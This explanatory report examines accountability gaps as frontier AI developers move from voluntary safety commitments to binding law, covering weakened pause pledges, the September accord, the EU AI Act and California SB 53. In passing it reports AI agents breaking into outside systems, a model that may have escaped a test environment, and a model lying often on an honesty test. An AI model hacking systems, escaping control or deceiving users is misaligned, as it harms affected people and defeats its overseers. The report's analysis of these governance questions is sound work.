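# Accountability gaps during the shift from voluntary to mandatory AI oversight

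## What is the gap between voluntary and mandatory oversight?

An oversight gap is a period when the firms that create a known risk have no working safeguard of their own against it, and no regulator or court can yet enforce a rule against them. Such gaps can open when an industry moves from self-regulation, where firms or their trade bodies set and police their own rules with no legal penalty for breach, to binding rules, which are legal duties that a regulator or court can enforce with a penalty or an order.

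Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have been moving from voluntary to mandatory oversight since 2023. In July of that year, seven companies accepted the eight voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). No law required the companies to make or keep these public promises, which included having outside experts probe new models for dangerous abilities and publishing reports on the results. Eight more companies joined in September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the promises as "an important bridge to government action". The companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. If the promises end early or the law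 arrives late, there is a gap in which neither applies.

### The parts of accountability

Mark Bovens's 2007 paper *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* proposed a definition of accountability that an observer can check against the facts. It is narrower than the everyday meaning, which is often little more than good conduct. Under this definition, an actor, such as a minister or a company, must explain its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an inspectorate. The forum can question the explanation and judge the conduct, and the actor may face consequences if the judgement is bad. For example, a restaurant owner whose kitchen has poisoned its guests is accountable to the food inspector because the owner must open the records, and the inspector can ask why the refrigerator was off and close the kitchen. Later scholars usually divide accountability into the same steps of explanation,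 debate and consequence, as in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*.

According to Bovens, being held to account differs from merely providing information because the actor may face consequences, even if no one ever imposes them. These can include fines, vetoes or ruinous publicity, and they can come from someone other than the forum, as when an ombudsman exposes a failing and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Publishing information is not enough by itself, because no particular body has to examine it. The duty to explain can come from a statute, but Bovens also allowed for obligations that actors take on themselves, such as voluntary audits, so a voluntary commitment could in principle amount to accountability.

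Most voluntary commitments stop short of full accountability. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced that sixteen companies from several continents had signed a fuller set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, holds a copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies signed by name, so it is clear who is accountable. They also agreed to provide much of the explanation that accountability requires. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework, which is a developer's plan for testing its models and deciding which safeguards each level of danger requires, and to give public reasons if its approach changed. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below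 the limits they had set.

The commitments give no outside body the right to question the companies. Under the heading on "accountable" development, the companies agreed to maintain internal governance frameworks and to assign roles and resources. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risk, but they could withhold commercially sensitive information if they judged the harm of disclosing it disproportionate to the benefit. The commitments include no penalty for a breach. In the UK government's announcement, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

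The press, customers and researchers can judge whether a company keeps its voluntary commitments, but they cannot compel it to answer. A defender of voluntary commitments can still call these groups a forum, and a bad reputation a consequence, since Bovens counted journalists among possible forums and bad publicity among possible consequences. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on how far their publicly disclosed behaviour matched the White House commitments. A scorer with only public evidence has trouble telling a company that has no safeguard from one that has not disclosed its safeguard. Wang and colleagues concluded that companies should proactively disclose how they meet their promises, in a form that others can verify.

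Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applied Bovens's test to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers and rated them "failing" on accountability, the lowest of four grades. The US Food and Drug Administration's regime for AI medical devices received the highest, "strong", because its reviewers see evidence before a device goes on sale, its advisory committees debate in public, and the agency can order a recall or withdraw authorisation. These are one analyst's ratings. Rost found that none of the test's three conditions functions for the AI developers, which seems too harsh on the first, since published frameworks do give outsiders some information. The finding is hard to dispute on the other two, the forum and the consequence. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, similarly concluded that at most laboratories an outsider can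 ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. They describe a route from publication through contract to law, in which a contract would give an outsider the power to stop a project before any statute did.

### From a bill to the first fine

A binding rule can supply the missing forum and consequence, but seldom does so on the day the legislature passes it. A law starts as a proposal, which binds nobody and which lawmakers may rewrite or abandon. Enactment is the day they pass it, but the duties begin on the application date, which may be years later. Penalties become possible on the enforcement date, which may be later still. The first penalty comes after that, because a regulator has to discover a breach, investigate it and hear the firm's side.

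European Union law adds one more date, because a regulation can "enter into force", or begin to exist as law, long before it applies. Entry into force commonly comes twenty days after publication. *What is the difference between 'entry into force' and 'date of applicability'*, a public note from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), explains the distinction. Nobody can enforce the obligations until the application date. National authorities may issue certificates under the new rules in advance, but only with a later start date marked on them. Lawyers call the interval between the two dates *vacatio legis*, and legislators create it so that authorities and firms can prepare their systems, procedures and documents.

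The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, shows what that preparation involves. The European Commission's *Recital 179* reproduces the drafters' explanation of their original timetable. They wanted the bodies that check and certify AI systems to be working before the main duties began. They also wanted codes of practice ready in time for developers to demonstrate compliance, and national governments to have set the fines. The Act's bans on certain uses of AI were the one exception to this order. They applied from 2 February 2025, but the provisions on penalties applied only from 2 August 2025, so for six months the Act offered no fine for breaking the bans. The drafters still thought an early ban worthwhile, partly because it could affect other proceedings, such as civil cases.

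Preparation can also run late. When the EU postponed some of the Act's duties in July 2026, its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision and certification, which had made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers expected.

These delays need not leave a risk unchecked if the voluntary safeguard lasts until the legal one works. The companies that made the White House commitments intended to keep them until regulations "come into force". EU lawyers use that phrase for the day a law begins to exist, which may be years before anyone has to obey it. On that reading, the commitments would lapse too early, though the drafters were writing for an American setting and probably did not intend this. A promise meant to cover the interval has to last at least until the legal duties apply, and preferably until someone can enforce them.

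### Withdrawal, delay and coverage

Oversight gaps differ in what causes them, and so in what would close them. The examples below are invented.

- Withdrawal gap: a voluntary safeguard ends early. A company that makes chatbot companions for teenagers has an independent panel of child psychologists review every update. In May it dissolves the panel to save money, while a bill that would require such reviews is still in committee. Nobody outside the company reviews the updates that follow.
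- Delay gap: a binding rule is late or postponed. A law requires hospitals to use only certified triage software from January 2027. The standards body has not finished the test that certifiers need, so the legislature moves the date to January 2029. The makers never had a voluntary scheme, and patients spend two more years with software that no outsider has checked.
- Coverage gap: a law is in force, but its definitions or thresholds miss the event. A statute obliges developers to report serious accidents involving any model that cost more than $100 million to train. A model that cost $5 million gives a factory faulty instructions and a worker is hurt. The developer has no duty to report it, and the regulator has no power to ask.

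Withdrawal and delay gaps often overlap, as a firm may drop its safeguard because it expects a law that is then delayed. Keeping the voluntary commitment would close a withdrawal gap, and bringing the law into force on schedule would close a delay gap. Waiting does not close a coverage gap, which lasts until someone amends the law or adopts a voluntary safeguard for the cases the law leaves out.

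### Measuring a gap

The length of a gap depends on which date counts as its end. Suppose a firm stops outside testing of its models on 1 March 2026. A law requiring such testing passes on 1 September 2026, its duties apply from 1 January 2028, and fines become possible on 1 July 2028.

| End of the gap | Date | Length | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enactment | September 2026 | 6 months | How long did the firm operate before it knew what the law would demand? |
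| Application | January 2028 | 22 months | How long could the firm skip outside testing without breaking this law? |
| Fines possible | July 2028 | 28 months | How long could the firm skip testing without risking a fine? |

The shortest figure is useful for judging how quickly the legislature reacted, but it is misleading for almost any other purpose because the firm still does not have to test its models on the day the law passes. A researcher studying accidents would normally use 22 months, since a law-abiding firm will have resumed testing by January 2028. For someone asking who could have held the firm to account, the gap is also 22 months if a regulator or court can order the firm to test from January 2028, because the rule is enforceable from that day, but it is 28 months if nobody can act until fines begin six months later.

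Under the same law, the firm could have made the gap much shorter by keeping its outside testers until January 2028. The gap would then have been zero measured to the application date, and at most six months measured to the date of the first possible fine. The legislature can also lengthen a gap. If it had first chosen January 2027 and then postponed the duties by a year, 12 of the 22 months would be a delay gap.

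The new law may also never apply to an accident that happens during the gap. Suppose an untested model causes serious damage in February 2027. New regulatory duties normally apply only to later conduct, so the fines that become available in July 2028 would not cover it. The regulator could fine a failure to test in March 2028, after the duties apply but before fines start, only if the legislature allowed it to penalise earlier breaches. Older law, such as the law of negligence, might apply in either case.

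### Harm and answerability

Two separate questions follow. One is whether harm rises during the gap. The other is whether anyone answers for the harm that occurs.

An incident is an event in which a product or system caused harm or came close to it. The number of incidents tends to grow with exposure, the amount of activity that could produce them, such as miles driven or hours of AI agent use. If a firm has 10 incidents in a million hours of use before it drops its safeguard and 30 in six million hours afterwards, the count has tripled but the rate has fallen from 10 per million hours to 5. Recorded incidents may also fall while actual harm rises, because a firm that dismisses its outside testers loses people who would have noticed problems.

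A single incident can be enough to answer the second question. The test is whether any forum could demand an explanation from the firm, and whether the firm could have faced consequences if the explanation was poor. Harm may stay flat while nobody has the power to question a firm, perhaps because the firm is careful or lucky. Harm may also rise while firms do answer for it, for instance in court or through a bridging mechanism, a temporary arrangement that keeps firms answerable until a regulator can enforce the permanent rules. A finding that accidents did not increase would therefore not show whether the victims of any one accident had a forum they could turn to.

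Accountability concerns past conduct, but Bovens observed that actors often expect a negative judgement and change course to avoid it. If AI developers do the same, a gap in which nobody can judge them removes one of their reasons for caution, and any effect on harm might appear only some time after the gap opens.

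## Which safety promises have AI companies weakened, and what replaced them?

By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to stop work on a model they could not make safe, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The newer arrangements are mostly ways to check and explain what a company does, such as risk reports, outside auditors, board committees and a government review before release. None of them requires a company to hold back a model it has failed to make safe.

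### The promise to pause

The White House commitments of July 2023 covered testing, security and disclosure, but did not require a company to stop if the tests went badly. Anthropic went further that September in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into "AI Safety Levels" by how dangerous they could be and set safeguards for each level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's models outgrew its safety procedures.

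The Seoul commitments of May 2024 contained a similar limit, and many of the frameworks promised there appeared around the Paris AI summit of February 2025. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, by Wildeford, listed new or updated ones from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42. Wildeford defended these promises as a normal early stage of regulation, since airlines adopted safety practices through trade associations before regulators wrote them into law, but warned that a company could withdraw from them at any time and for any reason, with few immediate repercussions.

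| Company | Earlier promise | Later position | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training if safeguards fall behind | February 2026: no general promise to pause alone | Removed |
| OpenAI | December 2023: release only models rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards, and stop developing any rated "critical" | April 2025: may loosen its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Made conditional |
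| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put deployment or development on hold, or add further protocols, if a model reaches a danger threshold before its safeguards are ready | February 2025: may adopt its safeguards only if other developers adopt similar ones | Made conditional |
| Meta | February 2025: stop developing a model of "critical" risk and withhold one of "high" risk | By June 2026: on the Future of Life Institute's list of companies that had weakened or voided their pause pledges | Weakened or removed |

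### Anthropic's new policy

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. The company mainly argued that pausing alone could backfire. If one developer stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

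Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes him as saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Finding that a model was dangerous could have forced a costly halt, so the company's own testers had a reason to avoid that finding. Karnofsky did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

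Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) added chapters on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review of those reports. It also separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it will do by itself, and an appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors. TIME reported when the policy came out that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders thought both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has the same chapters and appendix.

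In Bovens's terms, Anthropic now explains its conduct more fully and has invited outsiders to question it, but it has given up the consequence it once attached to inadequate safeguards, a pause in training. Even if a reviewer concludes that a model's safeguards are inadequate, Anthropic may continue training it. The external review is a real addition, but it cannot replace the pause because it serves a different purpose.

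Dropping the promise also carried little legal risk. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. According to Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group the Midas Project, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before the law took effect. That framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary, so Anthropic could rewrite it two months later without changing the document that the state can enforce.

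### Conditional promises and narrow readings

OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept more of their original wording than Anthropic did, but made their promises depend on what their rivals do. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, before loosening a requirement in response to a rival, the company would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind reasoned that its safeguards would protect society only if all the relevant developers had similar ones. Both positions are defensible, since a single cautious firm cannot remove a danger that its competitors also create. However, the promises are weakest when competition is most intense, and each company decides for itself whether its conditions have been met.

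A company can also weaken a promise by interpreting it narrowly, without changing its wording. In one of Gallagher's two examples from February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. Under the company's framework, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its safeguards might not appear to meet the required standard. It then argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear.

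Google's case concerned an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new risk evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the earlier model's evaluations applied, and later that Google had run additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers from the timing that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, which would mean the public used it for seven days before Google announced it. No independent body could settle the dispute in either case before the model shipped.

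xAI has a poorer record than either company. It published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and finished a fuller version in August, six months after the deadline that it had set itself under the Seoul commitments. The new version contained an unusually clear rule: xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI's explanation was that the rule did not apply to a model built for coding. Gallagher objected that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts on a user's behalf. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit.

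Companies have also weakened their promises about military use. In 2018, after employee protests, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford recounts that it withdrew that commitment early in 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind as companies that once banned military applications and reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic's change was partial, since it still sets limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

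### The AI Safety Index

The finding about pause commitments comes from the index's July 2026 edition. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The institute averaged the experts' grades and kept the individual ones confidential. The table shows the overall results and those for the two areas most closely related to accountability.

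| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

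Anthropic ranked first, although the reviewers wanted it to reverse its retreat on pausing. They called the changes at the four leading companies "moving goalposts" and thought these changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. They also doubted whether anyone inside the companies could order a halt. OpenAI's leadership can override its internal Safety Advisory Group, and the reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a deployment without the executives' agreement. Z.ai, a Chinese developer that signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu, had still not published a safety framework.

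As legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks describing how they manage risk, but they promised less about what they would do if they could not manage it. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. The reviewers objected that the new documents sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who makes decisions.

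The institute is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that it has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Four of the nine companies, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not answer its survey, which may have lowered their marks for transparency. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open-weight models, which customers can download and modify. It argued that its customers can add the safety controls they need, and that models anyone can inspect are a check on a few firms deciding in private what is safe.

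Mistral's objection has some force against the grades, which depend on what the panel thinks a responsible company should do. It matters less for the finding about pause commitments, because a sceptical reader can check that by comparing successive versions of the companies' frameworks, without accepting the panel's views on catastrophe. How much the changes weakened the frameworks is a matter of judgement, so the panel's leanings matter more there.

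### Federal review before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary way for the US government to examine advanced models early. The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and the procedure works as follows:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
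- The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model that they are still building qualifies.
- A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
- The developer and the government choose together which partners get this early access.

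The 30 days are a maximum, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to TechTarget. The order gives the government no power to block a release after that, and it expressly rules out using the scheme to create a mandatory licence or permit. The test measures only cyber abilities, so being able to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology test major models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order adds a narrow safeguard by making a similar arrangement available to every developer and involving the intelligence agencies. The research service warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the government defines covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short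 to find the risks.

Outsiders cannot easily check how the scheme works. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, and that the order does not publicly define a covered model. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, assess the models before the agencies decide.

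The review is voluntary in law but less so in practice, especially for companies that sell to the government or whose models worry its security agencies. TechTarget expected that companies with government contracts might unofficially be required to take part. The administration has also used other means to restrict a model. According to the Congressional Research Service, it required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers that saw this happen to a competitor have good reason to cooperate with the review. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such measures affect companies' compliance.

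### The September accord

The companies made their newest shared promises on 29 September 2026, when the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a two-page agreement with Trump. The agreement followed several incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, including the AI company Hugging Face's. The UK has a separate voluntary arrangement, the Dumfries House Principles.

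Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, called the American agreement the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", while Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, called it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". These are almost certainly the same document, because both reporters describe an agreement that the same six companies signed after the same White House meeting, with the same four parts and nearly identical language about models that hack into technical systems.

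Each company agreed to set up four layers of checks:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
- An internal team that tests whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

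The external audit is the most important addition. Six companies have now promised to let an outsider examine their controls, which the Seoul commitments did not require. But the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, a weaker forum than a regulator or a court, and a company faces no penalty for ignoring the findings. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the agreement in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open.

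A company that follows all four parts of the accord will know more about whether its safeguards work, and its directors will find it harder to claim ignorance. But the accord does not restore the pause commitments, because the company has not agreed to any level of danger at which it must stop.

The agreement had no dates until 3 December 2026, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. SpaceX took part in place of xAI, which it now owns. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company promised to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The wording on the board committee is softer. The companies "will aim to" have it meet by the same day to review compliance,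 according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards, which the companies will write themselves. Gallagher had warned months earlier that an audit achieves little if the company sets itself an easy test. In financial auditing, by contrast, a separate board writes the accounting rules under a federal regulator's supervision. The companies also have not agreed on a deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

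## Which binding AI rules apply now, and when do the rest begin?

As of December 2026, authorities in Europe and the United States can enforce two sets of binding rules on frontier AI. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Under California's SB 53, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 or later.

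| Rule | Main duty | Applies from | Penalties possible from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: original bans | Avoid prohibited uses, such as manipulative systems | 2 February 2025 | 2 August 2025 | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| AI Act: general-purpose models | Document the model; for the most advanced, assess and reduce large-scale risks | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
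| AI Act: models on the market before 2 August 2025 | The same | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| AI Act: transparency | Disclose chatbots, label deepfakes, mark AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 (marking by older systems: 2 December 2026) | Same dates | €15 million or 3% |
| AI Act: new bans | Keep AI from producing non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
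| AI Act: stand-alone high-risk systems | Manage risks and prove compliance | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| AI Act: high-risk AI inside regulated products | The same | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Report large training runs and safety tests to the federal government | 2024 | Revoked 20 January 2025 | None now |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
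| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Label AI output, manage risks | 22 January 2026 | January 2027 at the earliest | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Disclosures to the state and whistleblower protection; later a framework and annual audit | 1 January 2027; 1 January 2028 | Same dates | Civil penalties, higher for repeat violations |
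| Colorado SB 26-189 | Tell consumers about automated decisions | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | $20,000 per violation |

For most companies, the EU maximum is the higher of the two figures. The original bans applied before enforcement began. The provisions on fines have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission's AI Office and national authorities start enforcement.

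### General-purpose models in the EU

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many different tasks. Since August 2025, anyone who brings a new one to the EU market has had to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

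The Commission could not punish breaches of these duties during the first year. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office spent that year receiving information and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. In Bovens's terms, the companies had a forum that questioned them but could not fine them for poor answers.

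Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from a developer, test its model, require safeguards, and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 of the Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with these requests. The fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be up to €600 million.

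The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm, which represents developers in the EU, found the office very cooperative before that date. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received the requests. The Commission later sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their safety incidents. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. If it does not, EU law has a gap in one of its otherwise strongest areas.

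In late November, the steps that Uuk (2026) describes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* were still questions, with no order or fine. Uuk also summarises an open letter from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who want the Commission to move to evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

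That capacity is small. The Commission told Soares (2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*) that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 on its regulation and compliance team and 38 on its AI safety team. It has asked for 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged early use of the new powers, told Soares that the office should focus on the few companies with the most capable models.

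Most large developers use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to obey the Act and must show its compliance in some other way.

Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This grace period mainly helps companies that still sell or build on older models, because developers replace their leading models within months. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, for example, so that model does not qualify.

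### The Digital Omnibus

The EU postponed a different part of the Act, the duties for "high-risk" AI. These duties cover stand-alone systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a school place, and AI used as a safety component in products such as toys and medical devices. The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law delaying the duties came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of them would have applied.

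According to a summary by the law firm Cooley (2026), the start date of the rules for stand-alone systems moved by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI inside regulated products moved by 12 months, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The duties on general-purpose models and the Commission's power to enforce them kept their original dates.

The European Union said it postponed these duties because technical standards and national supervision were running late. This reason has some merit. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the law, while a company without one has to decide what "appropriate" accuracy or human oversight means and risk the regulator disagreeing. But standards are only one way to comply, so their absence made compliance riskier and more expensive, but not impossible.

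Governments also caused some of the delay. They had until 2 August 2025 to tell the Commission which national body would be the contact point for the Act. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the start of enforcement.

Civil-society groups such as European Digital Rights opposed the postponement because these systems' decisions already affect people. The EU's data protection authorities acknowledged practical problems with the timetable, but in January 2026 they warned about the effect of a delay on fundamental rights.

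The text of the amended law gives critics a stronger argument. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design. Selling one unit before that date exempts later units of the same type and model. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting the new requirements. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. The 16-month postponement gives companies more time to launch products that may never have to comply.

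The delay matters to frontier developers mainly when they sell such tools themselves. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office now has exclusive power to supervise most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If a developer built a recruitment tool on its own model, the AI Office would supervise both, but the high-risk rules would not apply to the tool until December 2027.

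### The revoked federal order

The federal government required AI developers to report on their models before California did. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. Developers training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the model's safety test results. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to collect these reports every quarter, but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

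California's law took effect more than eleven months later, and until then no American law specifically required frontier developers to report their safety tests to a government. The cause was unusual because the safeguard that ended early was a binding rule. A president can cancel an executive order with a signature, so a duty based on one may be no more durable than a company's promise.

### What SB 53 requires

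The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026, after the governor approved it on 29 September 2025. Lawmakers no longer thought voluntary publication was enough. According to the bill, the major developers had made safety frameworks an industry practice, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public.

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates. The main duties are these:

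- A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and give its reasons within 30 days of any material change.
- Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a new model. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part.
- Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The default is every three months, but a company can set another reasonable schedule.
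- Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The last duty is narrower than it looks. A "catastrophic risk" involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A "critical safety incident" is one of four events:

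- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
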